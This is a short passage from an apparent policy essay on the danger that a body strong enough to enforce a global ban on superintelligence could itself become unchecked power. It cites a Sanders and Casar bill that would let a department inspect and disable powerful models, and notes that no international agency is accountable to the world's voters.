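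Enforcement is also dangerous because a government strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence might become the unchecked power that people feared. The department in the Sanders and Casar bill could inspect powerful models and order companies to disable them. In a single democracy, courts could review such orders and voters could replace the politicians behind them. An international agency with the same powers would need similar checks, but no institution yet lets the world's people remove those who govern them.
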